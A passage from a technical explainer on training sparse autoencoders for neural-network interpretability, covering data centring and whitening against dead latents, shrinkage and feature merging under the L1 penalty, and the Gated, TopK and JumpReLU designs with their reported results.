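The simplest remedy is to set b_d to the centre of the data before training. This has the same effect as centring the data and adds no computation when the SAE runs. If the shift w·μ is what kills latents, removing it should revive them immediately. Simon and colleagues found that the share of latents dead at the start of training fell from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3.

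The benefit of centring lasted through training. Without centring, about 75% of latents at layer 24 of ESM3, where γ is about 8, were dead at the end of training. AuxK, the extra loss that Gao and colleagues use to revive dead latents, reduced this to about 25%, and centring kept it near zero. Normalising each vector separately with LayerNorm reduced it to about 20%, but the resulting latents captured fewer biological concepts than those of an SAE with no preprocessing.

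To count these concepts, Simon and colleagues used annotations from a protein database, such as types of site or region within a protein. A concept counted as captured if a single latent could identify it with an F1 score above 0.7. The F1 score is high only when a latent finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. Out of 187 concepts, the SAEs captured:

| Latents | Without centring | With centring |
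|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The smallest centred SAE captured more concepts than an uncentred one four times its size. Much of this advantage may come from having more live latents. In a related test with 8,192 latents, only about 1,400 were alive without centring, fewer than the 2,048 in the small SAE. Simon and colleagues selected the 187 concepts from 833 because SAE latents from an earlier protein model had already matched them at least moderately well, so the concepts are not a random sample.

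Artificial data allow a more direct check because the true features are known. At γ = 40, the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest dictionary direction was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without it. Centring also cut the reconstruction error by a factor of about ten.

### Where centring helps less

On the language models GPT-2 and Pythia, centring made little difference by the end of training. At the start, some layers had dead latents (33% of latents in the worst layer of GPT-2 and 10% in the worst layer of Pythia-410M), and centring removed them all. But γ is low in these models, and Simon and colleagues could train SAEs on them without dead latents even when the input wasn't centred. Much early SAE research used these two model families, which may be one reason the inconsistent use of centring attracted little attention.

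Choosing between the mean and the geometric median can matter more than deciding whether to centre the input. The two nearly coincide for 15 of the 19 models, but in the other four, a few tokens have extremely long activation vectors. Suppose 99 vectors lie near (1, 0) and one lies at (0, 500). The geometric median stays close to (1, 0), while the mean is about (0.99, 5), which is five times as long as a typical vector and points in a very different direction. Subtracting the mean therefore gives the 99 ordinary vectors a large new offset.

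The percentages below are for latents dead before training, at the layer of each model where the choice of centre mattered most.

| Model | No centring | Mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B (images) | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B (images) | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT (text) | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large (text) | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

Mean-centring made the problem worse in three of the four models. ModernBERT is a language model, so the problem isn't confined to biology and images. The geometric median has no formula, but Weiszfeld's algorithm approaches it by repeatedly averaging the vectors, weighting each by the inverse of its distance from the current estimate. Simon and colleagues found that a sample of 500 tokens was enough.

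Most of this evidence concerns TopK SAEs, and the results for the original combination of ReLU and L1 are harder to interpret. Simon and colleagues tried four values of λ and aimed for an L0 of about 64, but for several models with a high γ, no run came close to that L0. An SAE with a much higher L0 might have fewer dead latents for that reason alone. At low values of λ, centring reduced the deaths caused by an offset, but it can't prevent those that a high λ causes later in training.

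A similar difficulty arose with JumpReLU, which gives each latent a learned threshold. On the image model DINOv2-L, centring reduced dead latents from 62.8% to zero at an L0 near the target. It also eliminated dead latents on AlphaFold3 and the genome model Evo1, but L0 rose above 640, ten times the target.

### When variation is concentrated in a few directions

Evo1 was also the only model on which centring didn't solve the problem for TopK SAEs. Centring reduced the share of latents dead at the start from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. Simon and colleagues traced this to Evo1's activations, which have 4,096 entries but 99% of their variance in just four directions. Latents whose encoder rows align with these directions have much larger signals than the rest, so they keep taking the places in the top k.

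This problem comes from competition between latents. After centring, no latent on Evo1 had a pre-activation that was always negative, so a plain ReLU would not have silenced any of them at the start.

PCA whitening removes the imbalance. It centres the data, rotates them so that the new coordinates are uncorrelated, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which gives every direction a variance of 1. On Evo1, it eliminated dead latents at the start of training. Simon and colleagues also tried partial whitening, which raised each variance v to the power 0.4 instead of making them all equal, and the share of dead latents fell steadily to zero. Rescaling the original entries without rotating them reduced the share only to 49%, because it left the correlations between entries in place.

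Centring and whitening address related problems. The average squared dot product between an encoder row w and the raw inputs is

(w·μ)² + wᵀΣw,

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the inputs vary around their mean. An offset adds one dominant direction, μ, and centring removes it. If Σ has dominant directions of its own, they remain until whitening evens them out.

Whitening also changes what the SAE learns. Without whitening, errors in high-variance directions tend to contribute more to the loss. After whitening, a direction that had a thousandth of another's variance counts just as much. This could waste latents on noise. However, Saraswatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, found that whitening improved SAEs' scores on SAEBench, a collection of interpretability tests. According to Simon and colleagues' summary of the result,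 whitening helps by making the loss closer to convex, and so easier to minimise.

An alternative called Active Subspace Initialization leaves the data unchanged and starts the latents in the directions with the most variance. On Evo1, this method kept most latents alive only when Simon and colleagues restricted the starting directions to a single line or plane, which defeats the purpose of a large dictionary.

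Simon and colleagues recommend starting b_d at the geometric median in most cases. They reserve whitening for layers where the effective number of directions, a measure of how evenly the variance is spread, is below about 2% of the vector's length. They found values this low in Evo1 and in some early layers of other models. In those early layers, 20–26% of latents were dead at the start even after centring.

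### Does centring make the code sparse?

Centring by itself does little to make a code sparse. At the start of training, about half the latents fire on an average input, whether or not the data have an offset. In the two-input example, two of the four latents fired on each input with or without centring.

With a large offset, about half the latents fire on every input and the other half never fire. Centring the inputs makes each latent fire on about half of them, with different latents responding to different inputs.

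This matters for the L1 penalty, which lowers the encoder biases to make latents fire less often. In the example without centring, the latent with the row (0.6, 0.8) has pre-activations of 6.8 and 5.2, so its bias has to fall below −5.2 before it fires on only one of the two inputs. The latent with the row (−0.6, 0.8) has pre-activations of −5.2 and −6.8. It would need a bias above 5.2 to fire, but its bias gets no gradient because it never fires. With centring, each latent fires on only one of the inputs from the start, and a moderate negative bias can make it more selective.

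Centring therefore allows training to reach a sparse code that depends on the input, but something else has to reduce the number of active latents. In the JumpReLU results on AlphaFold3 and Evo1, for example, every latent was alive after centring, but more than 640 fired on an average input. Subtracting μ and adding it back through the output bias directly removes the need only for latents that would otherwise fire on every input to rebuild μ.

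## What the L1 penalty costs: shrunken values, merged features and dead latents

In the 2023 recipe, most of the reduction in the number of active latents comes from the L1 penalty. From 2024 on, researchers traced three problems to this penalty: active latents have values that are too small, some latents represent a mixture of features, and others die before learning anything useful.

### Shrinkage in trained SAEs

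The lasso subtracts a constant from every non-zero weight, and an SAE with the same penalty should do something similar. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, looked for this effect in six SAEs, one for each layer of Pythia-70M, with 2,048 latents each. They averaged the squared error over the vector's 512 entries but summed the L1 term, so their λ of 0.002 should subtract 0.002 × 512/2, or about 0.51, from each value if features don't overlap. A feature with a strength of 2 would then have a value of 1.49, and a feature with a strength of 0.5 would have a value of 0.

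In every layer but the last, the reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the inputs. To correct this, Wright and Sharkey gave each latent a scaling factor between the encoder and the decoder. They froze the encoder, then trained the scaling factors, the decoder matrix and the decoder bias on 100 million tokens, with no sparsity penalty. Because the encoder was frozen, exactly the same latents fired as before. When they also trained the encoder, many more latents became active.

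| Layer | Length ratio before | Length ratio after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 93.8 | 78.8 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 76.2 | 69.5 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 85.3 | 75.2 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 85.1 | 75.7 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 67.6 | 61.8 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 73.2 | 61.3 |

The perplexities are the language model's when it runs on the reconstructions. On average, fine-tuning lowered the squared error by 9% and removed 24% of the extra perplexity that the SAE had caused. Training only the scaling factors lowered the error by 6% and removed 16% of the extra perplexity. In layer 6, the reconstructions already had the right length, but fine-tuning still lowered perplexity by almost 12, so retraining the decoder must have done more than undo shrinkage.

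The simple theory predicts that every latent loses the same amount, however strong or frequent its feature is. In layer 5, the amount that fine-tuning added back had almost no correlation with a latent's strength (−0.08), as predicted, but it correlated with how often the latent fired (0.57), which the theory does not explain. Wright and Sharkey also point out a kind of underestimation that their fine-tuning can't correct. Interference between features is a form of noise in the encoder, and in regression, noise in a predictor lowers its estimated coefficient.

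The length ratio also overstates shrinkage. A reconstruction lacks whatever the SAE failed to capture, so even an unbiased SAE produces vectors that are too short. If it misses 20% of the inputs' squared length, its outputs have about √0.8, or 89%, of the right length. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use a different measure,

average of ‖x̂‖² / average of x̂ · x,

which is 1 for an unbiased SAE, even an inaccurate one, and less than 1 if multiplying every reconstruction by a constant above 1 would reduce the error. In the hand-worked example from earlier, the centred input was (2, 1) and its reconstruction was (1.5, 0.5). The measure is 2.5/3.5, or 0.71. Dividing the reconstruction by 0.71 gives (2.1, 0.7) and cuts the squared error from 0.5 to 0.1.

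On a one-layer language model, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found values below 1 for ordinary L1 SAEs, and the values fell further as λ rose. This confirms that shrinkage occurs and that it worsens as the code gets sparser.

### Refitting the active latents

A more direct test is to keep the set of active latents and ask whether different values would have reconstructed the input better. Statisticians have long used this idea to correct the lasso, by letting it choose the predictors and then estimating their weights again without the full penalty. Gao and colleagues applied it to SAEs in four steps:

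1. They ran the encoder on an input and recorded which latents were on.
2. They froze the decoder and kept all the other latents at zero.
3. They adjusted the values of the active latents to minimise the squared error, without letting any value become negative.
4. They compared the new values with the encoder's.

In the hand-worked example, latents 1 and 2 were on with values of 1.5 and 0.5. Refitting raises them to 2 and 1 and removes the error completely.

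For ReLU SAEs trained with L1, refitting raised the values on average. For TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty, the changes were smaller and not biased upward or downward. Refitting reduced the reconstruction error and the language model's loss for both types, but it closed only part of the gap between them. The L1 SAEs must therefore also have had worse dictionary directions or activated worse sets of latents.

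Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a small synthetic model with 32 features and only eight dimensions to represent them. The model represents 22 of the features well and drops the rest. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the model's activations, then refitted two of the SAEs that had about four active latents per input, using 5,000 new activation vectors.

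| SAE | Active latents | Fall in squared error | Average change in active values |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.23 | 91.2% | +22.5% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.00 | 64.8% | −0.05% |

The rise of nearly a quarter is the clearest sign of shrinkage. The 91% fall in error is harder to interpret, because refitting also removed 65% of the TopK SAE's error. TopK has no penalty to shrink its values, so its error must have another cause, such as an encoder that makes only one pass. Some of the L1 SAE's error probably has the same cause.

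Before refitting, the average errors over three training runs were 0.0143 for L1 and 0.0106 for TopK. If the same percentages applied to these averages, refitting would reduce them to about 0.0013 and 0.0037, giving L1 the lower error. Gao and colleagues found the opposite on language models. Refitting is unusually effective in Bal's setting because it can adjust four values in only eight dimensions, so the percentages are a poor guide to larger SAEs.

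Lowering λ reduces shrinkage, but it also lets more latents fire. Bal counted a feature as recovered if some dictionary direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it, ignoring the sign. The results for L1 were:

| λ | Active latents | Squared error | Features recovered, of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% |
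| 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |

The SAE with the most shrinkage had by far the best dictionary. TopK recovered every feature when four latents were active but only 53% when six were, so the recovery rate depends heavily on how sparse the code is. With L1, choosing the sparsity also sets the amount of shrinkage.

### Two features in one latent

Refitting corrects the values of latents but can't fix latents that represent the wrong things. *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (Till, 2024) argued that the L1 penalty encourages SAEs to learn common combinations of features instead of the features themselves.

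Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both are always on together at strength 1, so that every input is (1, 1). An SAE can represent this input exactly in two ways:

| | Two separate latents | One merged latent |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary directions | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Code | 1 and 1 | 1.41 |
| L1 term | 2 | 1.41 |
| Number of active latents | 2 | 1 |

Merging lowers the L1 term by 29%. It also halves the number of active latents, so replacing L1 with a penalty on the number of non-zero values, or with a fixed budget of active latents, would not remove the incentive to merge.

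If two features never occur apart, one could reasonably call them a single feature. The argument is more troubling when each sometimes occurs alone. In the discussion below Till's post, a commenter showed that three latents can then give each case its own latent:

| Input | Row (1, −1), bias 0 | Row (−1, 1), bias 0 | Row (1, 1), bias −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature alone, (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
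| Second feature alone, (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both, (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only one latent is on at a time, while separate latents would need two for the last input. This encoder depends on the features having fixed strengths. For example, if the first feature occurs alone at strength 2, the latent for "both" also fires.

Till's main worry was that the extra latent for a combination takes the place of a latent for another feature. In an SAE with only three latents, a rare third feature might get none, because the reduction in the L1 penalty from giving a common pair its own latent can outweigh the error from missing the rare feature. A wider SAE has more latents, but it may use them for further combinations.

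Till used this to reinterpret a finding by Bricken and colleagues known as feature splitting. Their SAE with 512 latents had one latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose. Their SAE with 16,384 latents had one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. Bricken and colleagues suggested that the language model has many such fine-grained features and that small SAEs summarise them. On Till's account, the model might have one feature for "the" and others for the subject of the text, and larger SAEs have room for more combinations of these features.

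As a remedy, Till proposed an extra penalty on the cosine similarity between dictionary directions, since combinations point in similar directions when they share a feature. One commenter tried a version of it on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, from 0.846 to 0.828, with about the same number of active latents. This doesn't show that the new directions are closer to the model's features.

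### A test with known combinations

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested the argument on data with known features. Each input combined one feature from each of two pairs, like an object that is either red or green and either a circle or a square. A small network compressed these four features into two dimensions, with the two colours at opposite ends of one axis and the two shapes at opposite ends of the other. SAEs trained on this network mostly learned the diagonals, which represent combinations such as "red circle". Changing λ and the learning rate over a hundredfold range did not reliably prevent this.

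Till's extra penalty didn't help here. The diagonals are at right angles to each other, as the original axes are, so the penalty is the same for both solutions. When Anders and colleagues penalised the absolute value of the cosine similarity, some dictionary directions collapsed onto each other.

A commenter objected that the SAEs' results weren't wrong, because any point in a plane can be described exactly using either set of axes, and the researchers had chosen one set arbitrarily when they made the data. Anders replied that the choice would matter in a language model, because someone who has latents for "the" in three different contexts has no obvious way to recover a latent for "the" itself.

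The objection is weaker for another version of the experiment, in which three-quarters of the inputs contained only one feature. Those inputs lie on the original axes, which gives a reason to prefer the original features over other descriptions of the data. The SAEs found the original features more often, but still not consistently.

In this case the penalty may not be to blame. Suppose all strengths are 1 and a fraction q of inputs contain two features. A single feature has an L1 cost of 1 along the original axes and 1.41 along the diagonals, where it needs two latents. A pair costs 2 along the axes and 1.41 along the diagonals. The averages are:

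| | Original axes | Diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| Average L1 term | 1 + q | 1.41 |
| Average number of active latents | 1 + q | 2 − q |

The L1 penalty is lower for the original features than for the diagonals when q is below 0.41, and the count of active latents is lower when q is below 0.5. At q = 0.25, both are lower for the original features, so an SAE that learns the diagonals has probably failed to reach the lowest loss. Till had also noticed signs of such failures in the first experiment, and suggested that very small SAEs may get stuck more easily.

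The two measures differ more clearly when the strengths vary. If every input is a pair whose strengths are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, an exact code needs two latents along either set of axes, apart from rare ties. But the average L1 term is 1 along the original axes and 0.94 along the diagonals, so L1 still favours the diagonals. This fits the experiment, in which independent strengths made the SAEs learn the diagonals even more cleanly.

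Larger sets of features should be less prone to merging. Ten colours and ten shapes make 20 features but 100 combinations, so each combination is rare, and a dictionary of combinations would need 100 latents instead of 20. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to find the separate features in such cases, but were less sure that they would separate two features that mostly occur together.

Merging can also be one-sided. Text about algebra is always text about mathematics, so an SAE can activate one fewer latent by including the direction for mathematics in its algebra latent. The mathematics latent then stays off whenever the subject is algebra. *A is for Absorption* calls this feature absorption and attributes it to optimising for sparsity. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reproduced it with artificial features and found that absorption depended on the strength of the sparsity penalty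 when the features did not always occur together.

Other research finds causes of merged features besides the L1 penalty. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features mixes correlated features because doing so reduces its reconstruction error. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports the same kind of mixing when the number of active latents is too low.

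### Dead latents at high λ

A large λ can also stop latents from firing at all. Simon and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on one layer of Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator, using four values of λ. They centred the inputs, so no latents were dead at the start. At the highest λ, 0.1, about 80% of latents died during training.

Soft thresholding may explain why latents are most likely to die early in training. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 and λ is 0.8, so the threshold is 0.4. A latent that points exactly along the feature has a dot product of 1 with it, and a value of 0.6 after thresholding. A latent that is still learning might have a cosine similarity of only 0.3 with the feature. Its dot product is then 0.3, below the threshold, so the penalty drives its value to zero. Once it stops firing, it gets no gradient that could turn it towards the feature. Raising λ gradually, as in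 Anthropic's 2024 recipe, keeps the threshold low during this stage.

Several methods are meant to revive dead latents or keep latents alive without changing the penalty. Ghost gradients add a training signal for latents that have been inactive for some time, based on how well they could reconstruct the SAE's remaining error. Simon and colleagues found that this partly helped on some models. It did not revive latents that had died because of an offset, perhaps because the signal shrinks exponentially as a pre-activation becomes more negative. Anthropic reported in February 2024 that ghost gradients helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in its first tests on larger ones.

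The optimiser can also cause latents to die. Adam's running averages of past gradients become out of date when a latent is silent for many steps. If the latent then fires briefly, it may receive an update so large that it goes silent again. The SparseAdam variant updates the averages only for latents with a non-zero gradient. Simon and colleagues did not test SparseAdam, but they cite earlier work in which it substantially reduced the number of dead latents.

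### Changing the shape of the penalty

An obvious response to shrinkage is a penalty that pushes hard on small values and leaves large ones alone. In the same February 2024 update, Anthropic described an attempt to do this with the function

(A/B) tanh(Bf),

where f is a latent's value and A and B are constants. For small f the function is close to Af, so it behaves like L1. For large f it levels off, and its slope falls to almost nothing. With A = 1 and B = 2:

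| Latent's value | Slope of L1 with λ = 1 | Slope of tanh penalty |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.001 |

SAEs trained this way did better than L1 SAEs on the usual measures, recovering more of the language model's performance at a given L0, often by a wide margin. But their latents were much harder to interpret. Many more of them fired frequently, and the most active fired on over 10% of inputs. Anthropic tried a wide range of values for A and B and several small changes to the SAE, but could not fix this.

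L1 may be useful because it keeps penalising strong activations, which discourages latents from being strong on many inputs. In its simplest form, this explanation implies that a large enough tanh penalty would also remove the frequent latents, but it didn't, and Anthropic put the approach aside without an explanation. Sun and colleagues' later work suggests that some frequent latents reflect real properties of a model, though they may still be hard to interpret. The tanh experiment gave early evidence that better L0 and loss recovered do not guarantee a more useful SAE.

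Penalties with an exponent below 1 have a similar aim. *Improving SAE’s by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features* replaced each value in the penalty with its square root. The slope of √f is 1/(2√f), which falls from 5 at f = 0.01 to 0.5 at f = 1 and 0.25 at f = 4. On Pythia-70M, making this change and removing the weakest activations gave a lower reconstruction error with fewer active latents. But the slope becomes infinite as f approaches zero, so any small move away from zero raises the loss, even for a latent that would reduce the loss if its value were large. Training by small steps may therefore leave that latent at zero.

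Another approach, ProLU, keeps the L1 penalty but changes the activation function. ProLU uses the encoder bias to determine whether a latent fires, but doesn't add it to the latent's value. If the dot product of the encoder row with the centred input is 0.7 and the bias is −0.4, a ReLU outputs 0.3 but ProLU outputs 0.7. Konda and colleagues had used nearly the same function in 2014 with a fixed threshold. A small change in the bias usually has no effect on ProLU's output, so learning the threshold requires an artificial gradient. Gao and colleagues found that ProLU gave a better balance of sparsity and reconstruction error than ReLU. But the L1 penalty still applies to the values that the decoder uses, so it can still shrink them through the encoder weights.

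### Gated SAEs

Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed a more thorough separation. They observed that L1 is useful for detecting which features are present but harmful for estimating how strong they are. Their Gated SAE calculates the two separately:

p = W_gate(x − b_d) + b_gate

s = ReLU(W_mag(x − b_d) + b_mag)

f_i = s_i if p_i > 0, and 0 otherwise.

A latent is on when its entry in p is positive, and s gives its value. A second encoder matrix would make the SAE much larger, so each row of W_mag is the matching row of W_gate multiplied by a learned positive number. For each latent, the two paths therefore use the same direction but can have different scales and biases. With a gate bias of −0.4, a scale of 1 and a magnitude bias of 0, a dot product of 0.7 makes p 0.3, and the latent outputs the full 0.7. If interference produces a dot product of 0.26, p is −0.14 and the latent stays off.

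The difficulty is training the gate. Its output jumps from off to on, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it has none. The loss therefore has three parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ReLU(p)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_gate‖².

- The first term is the error of the real reconstruction, which uses the code f.
- The second is an L1 penalty on the positive values of p. Unlike the on-off decision, these values have a usable gradient.
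- The third is the error of a second reconstruction, x̂_gate, which uses ReLU(p) as its code. Without this term, nothing would directly push the gate biases upwards, and the penalty would keep lowering them. The gate has to keep a latent's p positive on the inputs where that latent helps.

The gate is in effect an ordinary L1 SAE whose shrunken values only determine which latents are on. To stop those values from distorting the dictionary, the second reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so its error can change the encoder but not the dictionary directions. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues let this error change the decoder too, the results got worse.

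"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" compared Gated and ordinary L1 SAEs on the MLP layers, attention layers and residual stream of a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Google's Gemma-7B. Training Gated SAEs with a second reconstruction takes up to 50% more compute per step, so the ordinary SAEs were given 50% more latents to compensate. At every site tested, Gated SAEs recovered more of the language model's performance at a given L0. At many sites, they needed only about half as many active latents for the same loss recovered. Their measure of shrinkage was also close to 1, the value for unbiased reconstructions.

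Correcting the values accounts for little of this improvement. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took a trained L1 SAE, froze its encoder and decoder directions, and learned only a new scale and bias for each latent's value. This removed the shrinkage but gave only a small part of the Gated SAE's advantage. The rest must come from better directions, which agrees with what Gao and colleagues found by refitting. The two experiments suggest that L1 causes most of its harm while the SAE is learning its dictionary, and that repairs made after training cannot undo it.

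The comparison may still somewhat overstate the advantage of Gated SAEs. L1 SAEs tend to have many very weak activations, which raise L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that removing these activations after training could close some of the gap.

They also asked people to judge how interpretable the latents were. Five raters examined 150 latents from SAEs for Pythia-2.8B, and seven examined 192 from SAEs for Gemma-7B, without knowing which type of SAE each latent came from. The raters marked each latent as interpretable (2), possibly interpretable (1) or not interpretable (0). Gated SAEs scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 and a p-value of 0.06. The study was too small to show that Gated latents are easier to interpret, but it gives no sign of the problem that the tanh penalty caused.

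The Gated SAE still relies on L1 to choose its latents. In the example of two features that always occur together, the penalty on the gate can be 2 for separate latents and 1.41 for a merged one, as before. A high λ can also push a latent's p below zero on every input, which leaves it dead. The researcher still has to find a suitable λ by trial and error, because the penalty controls the number of active latents only indirectly.

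## Replacing the ReLU: thresholds and fixed counts in place of L1

Gated SAEs still need an L1 penalty to select their latents. Two later designs, OpenAI's TopK (June 2024) and Google DeepMind's JumpReLU (July 2024), drop that penalty and make the code sparse through the activation function. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents for each input, and JumpReLU keeps every latent whose pre-activation is above a learned threshold.

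### False positives or low values

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, motivate JumpReLU with the same conflict that Konda and colleagues described in 2014. A latent's pre-activation is often slightly positive when its feature is absent, so a ReLU must either let these false positives through or use a lower bias, which also reduces the latent's activation when the feature is present.

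The paper on Gated SAEs has a similar case with numbers. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suppose that a latent's pre-activation is Gaussian, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when the feature is absent, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 when it is present. This gives:

| Activation function | Fires when feature is absent | Fires when feature is present | Average correct activation |
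|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, bias 0 | 50% | almost 100% | 2.00 |
| ReLU, bias −1 | 16% | 98% | 1.03 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1 | 16% | 98% | 2.03 |

The ReLU with a bias of −1 fires on the same inputs as the JumpReLU, but its values are only about half as large as they should be.

### TopK: a fixed number of latents

Makhzani and Frey proposed the k-sparse autoencoder in 2013, and Gao and colleagues adapted it to GPT-2 Small and GPT-4. For each input, their SAE works as follows:

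1. It subtracts the pre-encoder bias from the input and multiplies the result by the encoder matrix. There is no encoder bias.
2. It keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero.
3. It decodes the result as usual.

The main training loss is just the squared error, ‖x − x̂‖². Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU to guarantee the code is non-negative, but this makes no visible difference to training because the k largest pre-activations are almost always positive.

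With TopK, the researcher chooses L0 directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. In *Mind the Tail*'s (2026) results on image data, ReLU SAEs had an L0 of 6.75 with λ = 0.1 and 150.69 with λ = 0.01, while TopK SAEs with k set to 16 and 32 had L0 values of exactly 16 and 32.

A latent that never reaches the top k gets no gradient from the squared error. To revive such latents, Gao and colleagues add an auxiliary loss called AuxK. They treat a latent as dead if it has not fired in the last 10 million tokens, and compute the loss in three steps:

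1. They find the error that the live latents leave, e = x − x̂.
2. They take the dead latents with the largest pre-activations and decode them with the same dictionary, which gives an estimate ê of that error.
3. They add ‖e − ê‖², multiplied by a small coefficient, to the main loss.

This gives dead latents a gradient towards whatever the rest of the SAE fails to reconstruct. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) gives the usual settings as 512 dead latents and a coefficient of 1/32. Gao and colleagues also initialised each encoder row to point in the same direction as its decoder column. With both measures, only 7% of latents were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. In Anthropic's L1 SAE with 34 million latents, 65% were dead, although it was trained on activations from a different model.

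AuxK is still in use, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts it to transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. But AuxK mainly helps latents whose activations are too small to be in the top k. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* explains that AuxK doesn't speed up the recovery of latents that an offset in the data keeps permanently negative.

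### How much TopK improved on L1

Gao and colleagues compared designs with 32,768 latents each. At the same L0, TopK had a lower reconstruction error than a ReLU with L1, and the gap grew as the SAEs got larger. TopK's advantage was larger when they measured the language model's next-token loss. TopK's reconstruction error was about the same as the Gated SAE's.

Gao and colleagues also tested how well algorithmically generated rules, made of short word patterns with wildcards, could predict when each latent fires. At a similar L0, the rules for TopK latents correctly predicted more than 1.5 times as many of the true activations as the rules for ReLU latents, with only slightly more false alarms. They take this as evidence that TopK removes spurious weak activations.

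Some of this benefit is available without training a TopK SAE. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU SAE with a weak L1 penalty and then applying TopK or a threshold sometimes worked better than training with a stronger penalty. The weak penalty avoids much of the shrinkage, and the later step removes the weak activations.

Unlike L1, TopK gives every input exactly k latents, whether it contains a lot of information or almost none, which Gao and colleagues named as a limitation. The SAE also adapts to the value of k it trained with. If a researcher later allows slightly more latents, the error falls a little further, but with many more it rises substantially. Adding one-eighth of the loss for 4k to the loss for k during training fixed this, but slightly raised the error at k.

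### JumpReLU: a learned threshold for each latent

JumpReLU allows the number of active latents to vary. If z_i is the pre-activation of latent i and θ_i is its threshold, then

f_i = z_i if z_i > θ_i, and 0 otherwise.

The loss penalises the number of active latents instead of the sum of their values:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀.

The penalty is the same for a latent with a value of 5 as for one with a value of 1, so it does not push the larger value down.

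The difficulty is learning the thresholds. For a single input, a small change in θ_i usually changes nothing, so the slope of the loss is zero. But the *average* loss over all inputs does change smoothly. If θ_i rises slightly, the latent switches off on the few inputs where its pre-activation was just above the old threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived the slope of this average:

slope = (E[2θ_i d_i · (x − x̂)] − λ) × p_i(θ_i).

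Here d_i is the latent's dictionary direction, and the density p_i(θ_i) measures how many of its pre-activations lie near the threshold. The expectation E, taken over inputs whose pre-activation is exactly at the threshold, measures how much the squared error rises for each activation that a higher threshold removes. Removing an activation also lowers the penalty by λ. If the penalty falls by more than the error rises, the slope is negative and training raises the threshold.

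Suppose a latent's encoder row equals its dictionary direction, which is at right angles to all the others. Removing an activation of size θ raises the squared error by θ² and lowers the penalty by λ, so the threshold settles at θ = √λ. The exact L0 solution gave the same threshold for four latents at right angles.

No input in a batch is likely to fall exactly on the threshold, so the training code uses inputs within a narrow window around it. The window's width, ε, is called the bandwidth. With a batch of 4,096 inputs, a bandwidth of 0.001 and a density of 0.5 at the threshold, only about two inputs fall inside the window for a latent. A wider window includes more inputs, which makes the estimate less noisy but more biased. Because the true slope for one input is zero, the code uses an artificial slope inside the window. This technique is called a straight-through estimator.

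In this version of JumpReLU, the sparsity penalty changes only the thresholds. Only the reconstruction error trains the encoder and decoder weights, as in TopK without the AuxK loss.

### Results on Gemma 2

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs, each with about 131,000 latents, on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at three layers of Gemma 2 9B. At the same L0, JumpReLU consistently degraded the language model's predictions less than the Gated SAE did, and matched or slightly beat TopK. It was also more efficient to train than either, because it doesn't need the Gated SAE's second reconstruction or TopK's search for the largest pre-activations. Few of its latents died, even without an auxiliary loss.

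Five people rated 405 latents and showed no clear preference for any design. JumpReLU and TopK had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens, and the JumpReLU ones tended to be less interpretable. These high-frequency latents never made up more than 0.06% of the dictionary, or about 80 latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues thought it should be possible to penalise them directly, but warned that this might reduce JumpReLU's advantage in accuracy.

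The experiments covered only one language model in detail, though preliminary tests on Pythia gave very similar results.

### BatchTopK: a fixed average

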